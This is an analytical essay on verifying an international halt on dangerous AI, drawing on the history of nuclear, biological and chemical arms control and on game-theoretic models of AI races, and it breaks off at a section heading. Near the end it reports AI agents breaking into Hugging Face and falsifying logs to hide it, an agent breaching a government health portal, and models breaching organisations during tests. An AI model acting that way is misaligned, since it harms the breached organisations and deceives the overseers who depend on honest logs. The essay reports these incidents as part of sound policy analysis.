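Security guarantees, sanctions and norms among governments work on states, and with enough effort they might also work on states seeking dangerous AI. But if dangerous AI could run on a few dozen chips, an agreement would also have to restrain private groups, and these measures have never had to do that alone. Demand would be a problem even among states, because AI could bring them wealth as well as power.

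### What inspectors missed

The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on plants that states had declared, and Iraq built others in secret. Baker says Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections. UN teams destroyed the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Around the same time, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

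These discoveries led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and faster access to suspicious sites. According to Robichaud, it is in force in 140 states, but it is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq. That is generous to the system before the reform, because Baker finds that the older inspections repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Baker also finds that the strongest version, which includes the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure.

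This record is encouraging but short. States have made only a few known attempts to cheat under the strongest inspections, and a successful attempt might not be known, just as Iraq's record looked clean before 1991.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan exposed a different gap. His network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through private middlemen, beyond the reach of controls that focused on governments. After the network was uncovered in 2003 and 2004, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control such exports and outlaw trafficking to private groups. Robichaud thinks export controls held up surprisingly well even against this network. Khan's customers still had to build and run their own enrichment plants, whereas someone who buys smuggled AI chips gets a finished product.

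Inspectors did their job in North Korea, noticing in the early 1990s that the country's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. A deal with the United States froze the programme for several years but then collapsed. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, and neither the council nor any government was willing to go to war over the programme. NPT members have never tightened the clause that lets a state leave with three months' notice.

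Almost four years passed between North Korea's announcement and its nuclear test, and other governments did not prevent the test in that time. A state that expelled AI inspectors from a very large data centre might need only a few months to develop dangerous AI.

### Iran and the use of force

Iran stayed in the treaty while it hid part of its programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed the secret work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from those sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped observing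 the limits.

A state can also come close to building a bomb without breaking the NPT. The treaty lets members enrich uranium for civilian purposes, and Robichaud thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had been more patient. An AI agreement that leaves large data centres running would have a similar weakness.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and started a wider war with air strikes on 28 February 2026. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had already enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and by May 2026 had still not let IAEA inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. The strikes may have set the programme back, but they left outsiders less certain about what remained. Similarly, Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and inspectors found a secret weapons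 programme there ten years later.

The attacks on Iran show that states will use force to stop a project they fear, as Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would allow. But an attack can also end the inspections that would reveal whether it worked. A state with spare chips in storage could replace bombed ones more easily than it could replace enriched uranium.

### The regime in 2026

The members of the NPT review it about every five years. In May 2026 they ended four weeks of talks in New York without an agreed text, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected plants.

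Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that all three reviews failed over a single regional dispute and that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that the divisions cover disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, so removing the sentence about Iran would not have settled them. Negotiators had also cut the concerns about North Korea and a call for new US-Russian limits, and still could not agree. Their failure does not release any state from the treaty, and states at the meeting still supported its aims.

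Those limits had ended on 5 February 2026 with the expiry of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to deliver them. Russia had blocked inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would continue to respect the limits, but neither could properly check whether the other did.

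In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the hosts of an arms control podcast mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year, but Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains that the United States did not want to limit itself while China was expanding its arsenal.

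China refuses to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

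American and Russian leaders had kept some limits on their nuclear weapons since the 1970s, through several crises. An AI halt might need to last as long. New START's inspections ended over a war unrelated to the treaty, and its limits lapsed partly because of a third country that had never signed it. Either could happen to an agreement between the United States and China.

### The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons

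Baker makes the most detailed argument that inspectors could do for AI what they have done for nuclear weapons. He considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies and armies would worry about revealing secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Under the START I arms treaty, inspectors stayed around the clock at the other side's missile factories and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Baker roughly calculates that inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

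He attaches two conditions. Engineers would need to develop secure ways to check chips without revealing the data on them, and governments should set up a limited inspection system early and expand it later. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

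Wasil and colleagues draw similar conclusions from five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They think inspections were vital to the IAEA and to the ban on chemical weapons, and that the lack of them weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. They also recommend offering members something in return, as the IAEA does with help for nuclear energy, and giving the leading states extra influence. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

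Zaidi and Dafoe find a different reason for hope in the Baruch Plan. Proposals that would normally seem naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, because people feared the bomb, had just lived through a terrible war and trusted the scientists who called for control. A frightening enough AI accident might have a similar effect. They also show how quickly such support can disappear, and warn that a single episode cannot prove much.

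Time is the main weakness in this case. Governments took 29 years to get from the NPT to the Additional Protocol, and needed India's test and the discovery in Iraq to push them. Robichaud concludes that nobody should despair if the first rules on AI are weak, provided there are enough warnings. But the compute that dangerous AI needs may fall too fast to allow another 29 years of gradual improvement. Baker's argument also depends on ordinary chips not providing a way round the rules, the condition that falling compute requirements threaten most.

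### The case against the comparison

Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear safeguards work because bombs require special materials, which leave traces that instruments can measure. AI is mostly software, so they think it would be difficult or impossible to contain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can check a physical quantity against an agreed standard, whereas researchers have no test of a model's inner workings that all experts would accept as proof that it is safe.

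Both objections are strong against an agreement to monitor what finished models can do. They are weaker against a limit on training, which requires inspectors to find and watch chips, not understand software. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, but they do not leave unique traces as plutonium does, and a chip doing banned work looks much like one doing permitted work. Nuclear test bans are also easier to verify than a limit on training would be, because a network of about 300 stations monitors for the shock waves of nuclear explosions, and a training run produces no similar signal that can be detected from another country.

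*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mainly objects that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no clear line between civilian and military use. A model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make nerve agents. The paper exaggerates the difference, since enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve power stations or bombs, which is why other countries have been suspicious of Iran for two decades. A halt would not need such a line, because it would ban all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose. It would therefore sacrifice AI's civilian benefits, whereas the NPT let its members keep those of nuclear technology.

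Klyman and Piliero also point out that companies lead AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. They accept that governments can control the chips, but say that once a developer has released a model, almost nothing can stop it from spreading. They would rather limit what states do with AI. Their examples include the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres instead of ships, and a 2015 promise by the US and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Such rules can last as technology changes, but they assume that whoever has a dangerous system can control it.

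Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do, while the evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous is still largely theoretical. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit. Nobody knows of a similar point at which making AI more capable stops being useful, which would make it harder for whoever is ahead to stop.

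### How many failures a ban can survive

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't have to work perfectly to be useful. It allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons, and the world adjusted when other states built their own, because a new nuclear power could expect retaliation if it used its weapons. If one unaligned artificial superintelligence could end human control everywhere, a single failure might defeat the purpose of a ban on building it.

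Four states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every 14.5 years. If an AI ban failed at the same steady rate, the expected number of failures in 30 years would be:

30 × 4 ÷ 58 = 2.07

The chance of 30 years without a failure would be e^(−2.07), or about 13%. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, so a fairer test of the treaty might count only North Korea, which would raise the chance to about 60%. No one can derive an actual failure rate for an AI ban from nuclear history, but nonproliferation's record, though considered a success for nuclear weapons, would be a poor one for dangerous AI.

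Leaders might have more reason to obey an AI ban than a nuclear one. A nuclear weapon serves the state that builds it, while an unaligned ASI would threaten its builder as much as anyone else. If every government believed this, few would want to cheat. But a government that expected to control its ASI might want one even more than others once wanted the bomb.

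## Why the ban on biological weapons was harder to enforce

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs rare material that only special plants can make, but someone who wants a biological weapon can use the kind of laboratory that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is therefore the nearest precedent for a ban on something that small, ordinary facilities can produce. It had 189 member states, according to The Washington Times (2025). The convention has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades. Even so, hardly anyone has used biological weapons since 1972.

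### A treaty based on trust

The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, warning of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His administration also thought they added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, Nixon hoped the American example would encourage peace and understanding between nations.

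Since the United States had already disarmed without asking for anything in return, it had less reason to insist on checking other countries. Britain, which had proposed a treaty, thought verification was technically impossible. The negotiators left verification out of the convention, which took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons in war. The new convention also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them.

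The ban depends on what microbes are kept for. Members may keep dangerous ones in types and quantities they can justify for medicine, defence against disease or other peaceful uses, so an inspector who found a tank of bacteria would still have to work out its purpose. James Lewis of CEPA, a foreign policy institute in Washington, recalls that early arms controllers even considered restricting breweries, because their equipment could also be used to make biological weapons.

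A size limit on AI training avoids this difficulty as long as dangerous training runs are much larger than ordinary ones. If a few chips were enough to train a dangerous system, a limit low enough to be safe would also stop universities and small firms from doing harmless work. Governments might then have to judge what each owner was using the chips for, as they do with biological laboratories.

The convention also has almost no staff. Its support unit, which members set up in 2006, more than thirty years after the treaty was signed, has three full-time employees, according to Wasil and colleagues. Since 1987 members have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but no inspectorate checks the reports. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent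 members can veto an investigation. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the arrangement "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that looked after its official documents. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled huge quantities of pathogens, some for use on intercontinental missiles.

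In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the plant. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Proof of the Soviet programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections in both countries might have revealed the Soviet programme, and might also have removed one of the reasons for it by showing that the Americans had no such programme.

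Biopreparat is a warning against relying on staff to expose a secret AI project. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, exposure within the year would be almost certain. But Biopreparat operated for about sixteen years before Pasechnik left. Most of its employees probably knew only part of what was going on, so suppose that just 500 understood its purpose:

500 people × 16 years = 8,000 person-years

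1 defector ÷ 8,000 person-years = 0.0125% per person each year

At that rate, a project with 500 informed staff would have about a 6% chance of exposure each year. One case cannot establish the true rate, and Soviet scientists found it unusually hard to leave their country. Rewards and offers of asylum might also persuade more people to talk. But a government that controls its scientists closely can evidently keep a very large project secret for a long time.

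### Chemical weapons have inspectors

Dual-use technology can sometimes be inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses, yet its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), employs several hundred people and routinely visits chemical plants. It also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, a process completed in 2023.

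If one member accuses another, the OPCW can send inspectors at twelve hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse them. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This rule is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which would let either the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of its own territory. But no member has ever used the OPCW's rule, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

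A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons because an army needs chemical weapons in large amounts. Factories can declare what they produce, and inspectors can look for missing quantities. Microbes reproduce, so a state could account for all its samples and still grow a new stock from one of them. AI resembles both cases, because inspectors can count chips but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies.

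Inspectors also depend on governments to act on what they find. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council. The United States later accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but the organisation considered the evidence insufficient and did not open an official inspection.

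Acting on too little evidence is also dangerous. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan after a soil sample seemed to link it to nerve gas. Many experts later doubted the evidence. A treaty that allowed attacks on suspicious data centres could lead to similar mistakes, especially if the sites were small and looked like any other business.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

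After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the biological convention tried to add a verification system. A group of experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed. In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, complained that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also mention American concern about companies' trade secrets. Satisfying both objections would have been hard, because inspecting more laboratories more closely would also have exposed more secrets. The administration might have rejected a better draft too, since that year it also rejected the Kyoto climate agreement and announced that it would leave a missile defence treaty.

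Inspecting AI would be easier as long as inspectors had only a few hundred large data centres to visit. If they had to check tens of thousands of small sites, they would have to either miss cheats or intrude on many innocent businesses, which is the same problem that defeated the protocol.

### The American proposal to use AI

Verification stayed off the agenda until December 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. On 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised the convention's diplomats by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman immediately praised the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft.

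The goodwill did not last. In Geneva that December, Russian procedural objections cut the convention's annual meeting from three days to one, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records. The United States used that day to explain its proposal at a lunchtime event. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, notice worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end of his speech and did not explain how AI would help with it. The Trench, written by someone who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, gave an unfavourable account of the event. The United States had not submitted a working paper, and its officials avoided questions about how anyone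 would test such a system or keep people's trust in it.

Fluegel was more hopeful, and thought diplomats should take advantage of the political opening instead of studying the details of Trump's speech. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* takes a position in between, arguing that AI could help members collect and compare information but cannot create inspections they have not agreed to. This seems right. Software might detect that a country's scientific papers do not match its declarations, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and nobody has the right to do that under the present treaty.

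### The talks in 2026

The working group decides by consensus, so one objection can hold up the whole text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned wording on legally binding verification. Delegates spent part of one day working out whether "biannually" in an old English text meant twice a year or every two years.

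By the end of that session they had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, but no paragraph binds anyone until they agree on the whole document. The paragraphs on verification mainly set out what another working group would discuss. If the draft passes, members will have agreed only to begin detailed talks, after four years of negotiation.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic but warned that the process could collapse without agreement. Some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*), and the next review conference follows in 2027.

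The conference after that is due in 2032. An AI agreement could not wait five years between revisions. If the compute requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, the slowest of the main estimates, it would fall 243-fold in that time, so a training limit that was safe at one conference could be far too high by the next.

### Why so few people have used biological weapons

CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared. The convention probably did help, because governments that had such weapons now had to deny it. Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s remain the only known large-scale use by a modern state. But the Soviet Union built biological weapons despite being a member, so there must be other reasons why they have been used so little.

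Biological weapons are not very useful to an army. Lewis argues that they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the side that uses them. A secret stockpile cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and a government that revealed one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty. States with nuclear weapons had a more reliable threat.

Lewis also says that biological weapons are easy to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist programmes. She emphasises tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. A laboratory may have the right documents and equipment but still fail because nobody there has done the work before. Tacit knowledge is also easy to lose when a team breaks up. Programmes suffer further from political pressure for quick results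 and from secrecy, which leads managers to keep their specialists apart. On this view, Biopreparat was so large partly because the work was hard.

The best-known failure is that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. It had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists, but as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. A small, secretive group with little relevant experience ran the biological work, and the cult's leader valued loyalty over competence. The cult also made nerve gas, which it used to kill people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

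This barrier mainly stops outsiders. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though he died before trial. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the skills and equipment, and did not need an organisation like Biopreparat.

AI may also weaken the barrier. A 2025 laboratory study found that language models helped beginners less than some people had feared. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The beginners therefore lacked accurate advice as well as practical skill, and newer models that make fewer mistakes might help more.

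### Would tacit knowledge protect against dangerous AI?

Training a frontier model also takes experience. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together, choose and clean the data, and recognise when a run is going wrong. A group that obtained enough chips might waste them for months, much as Aum wasted its laboratories. This gives those enforcing an AI agreement some extra time, which calculations based on FLOP leave out.

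The need for expertise would probably delay dangerous AI less than it delayed biological weapons. A programmer can run an experiment, see the error and try again within hours. Code also works the same way on any suitable computer, so a team can publish its method as code that others can use without learning everything the team knew. The weights of a finished model contain the results of that skill, and somebody who copies them needs only the much smaller expertise required to run the model. AI systems that can do research might supply that expertise too.

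A more important difference is that the Soviet Union made biological weapons but did not use them, so other countries survived years of cheating that they knew little about. An unaligned ASI might be dangerous as soon as somebody built it, without anyone deciding to use it. Governments' reasons for leaving their biological weapons in storage would then offer no protection. Fear of harming their own side would help only if the builders realised that they could not control the system.

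### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI

The table compares nuclear and biological weapons with dangerous AI at two possible compute requirements.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI that takes 100,000 H100s | AI that takes 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical requirement | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Ordinary laboratory equipment and skilled staff | About $3.1 billion of chips | About $500,000 of chips |
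| Visibility | Special plants and detectable traces | Hard to tell from civilian work | A site that uses about 100 megawatts | A room that uses about 16 kilowatts |
| Civilian value of the technology | Electricity and medicine | Medicine, farming and food | Very high across the economy | Very high across the economy |
| Military value | High, mainly as a deterrent | Doubtful | Possibly decisive, if anyone can control it | Possibly decisive, if anyone can control it |
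| Private actors | None has built a weapon | A few attempts, mostly failures | Large companies lead | Small firms, criminals and individuals could take part |
| Cost of one failure | A new nuclear power, which others can deter | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Possibly the end of human control | Possibly the end of human control |

If dangerous AI requires 100,000 chips, it resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that matter most to inspectors. The equipment is expensive, few suppliers can make it, and the sites are conspicuous. If it requires only sixteen chips, it is much more like biological weapons, because the dangerous work fits into an ordinary building and inspectors would have to enter thousands of harmless ones. The requirement could fall from 100,000 chips to sixteen in about eight years if it dropped to a third of the previous year's level each year, or in about four if it dropped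 to a tenth.

Even then, chips would be easier to control than microbes in one respect, because an H100 can't be grown from a sample. If governments controlled the factories, the number of hidden chips would fall as old ones broke. This would not help much if the chips in ordinary computers were also good enough for dangerous AI. Lewis doubts that negotiators could set a lasting limit at all. Missile export controls use payload and range, which still describe what a missile can do, but he thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose a measure that would last as long.

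The rows on military value and the consequences of failure do not depend on the number of chips, and they are unfavourable to an AI agreement in both columns. The Soviet government risked breaking a treaty for weapons of doubtful usefulness. A government that expected ASI to give it a decisive advantage would have a stronger motive to cheat, and other countries might have less time to discover the cheating than the sixteen years they had in the Soviet case.

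Private companies also have a role in AI that they never had with either kind of weapon. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council on AI safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons and for better verification systems, but the United States opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

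AI companies would lose far more from a halt than drug makers or power companies lost from the weapons treaties. A vaccine manufacturer can obey the Biological Weapons Convention without giving up any products, and most nuclear power stations run on uranium not enriched enough for a bomb. Under a halt, AI companies could keep selling their existing models, but they could not build the more capable ones they expect to sell next. Governments would lose the tax revenue and economic growth that those models might bring.

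## Whether states and labs are willing to stop together

Companies and governments would both give up a lot under a halt. Each might agree to one if it thought the danger was great enough, but it would also want to know that its rivals were stopping.

### Racing by cutting corners

Competition can push developers to take risks they would avoid if they had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a care level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

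Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams settle where these effects balance:

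care = range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Care cannot go above 1. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 and five teams have an enmity of 1, each chooses a care level of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases with the same range of skill.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
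|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of each other's progress, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes less care in order to stay ahead.

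This seems to count against inspections, which would tell each side how far the other had got, but the teams in this model choose their level of care once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can hold back out of self-interest, without any government making them. At risk levels in between, either racing or holding back can last.

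In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A halt is closer to this model because it depends on each side noticing quickly when the other cheats. Inspectors could also limit the harm from sharing information by reporting whether a rival is obeying the limits without revealing its methods.

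### When breaking a halt pays

Take two rivals that have agreed to halt. Count a halt that both keep as 0, building a safe ASI alone as a gain of 10, and a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, a rival that breaks the halt alone can expect:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. The rival will act on its own estimate of *p*, which may be far from the true value.

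Now suppose that losing to a rival's safe ASI has a payoff of −10. Suppose too that if both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as if only one raced. The table shows one side's expected payoffs.

| What the two sides do | If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% | If it puts the chance at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival halts | 4.5 | −12 |
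| It halts and its rival races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

At 5%, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. At 20%, neither side gains by breaking a joint halt, but a side that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−20) than by stopping (−28). Stopping alone would not remove the danger, and the rival would win the prize.

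The 20% case is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If either doubts the other, he goes after a hare instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to ASI is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with a table in which two countries that hold back get 5 points each, while one that races alone gets only 3. Both papers assume that racing is very dangerous even for the winner, which a government that puts the danger at 5% would not accept.

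The example also shows how much trust a halt needs. A side should halt only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above:

10 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (100 × *p*)

If *p* is 10%, a government has to be 90% sure that its rival will stop too. If *p* is 20%, it has to be only 40% sure, and if *p* is 30%, only 23% sure. Inspections matter most to governments that think the danger is barely large enough to justify stopping.

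All these figures depend on invented payoffs. If winning were worth 50, a side would gain by breaking the halt at any chance of catastrophe below 33%. If a catastrophe instead meant a loss of 1,000, it would gain only below 1%. The figures also assume that a second racer adds no danger, which favours racing. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that rivals would become less careful. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a side would do better to stay out of the race if joining would raise that chance by more than eight percentage points.

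*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the size of the leader's advantage in a similar model. Close rivals are the most likely to race, since a little haste could decide who wins. A side that is further ahead may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. Doubt about whether ASI is possible makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can count on winning. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, but that the scope for one currently appears limited. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one co-author, Anthony Aguirre, has proposed his own compute cap.

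### What the companies did

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company would make this change if it expected its competitors to continue development while it paused.

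That summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

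Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a delay to its largest planned run, which went ahead on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

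Companies are therefore willing to stop for a while after a serious accident, even with rivals close behind. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and its rivals had not promised to stop training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

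The promises that followed were much narrower. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Evaluators can warn people about a dangerous model, but neither company had agreed to train less if the other did.

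Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He argues that careful companies can decide for themselves when to wait, but leaving the decision to each company would not stop one that chose to go ahead.

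Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in an essay of 22 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and said researchers would have to leave the "default path". Wang had earlier helped propose deterrence by sabotage, so he may not support a joint halt even though he fears superintelligence.

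### Two weeks alone, two months by law

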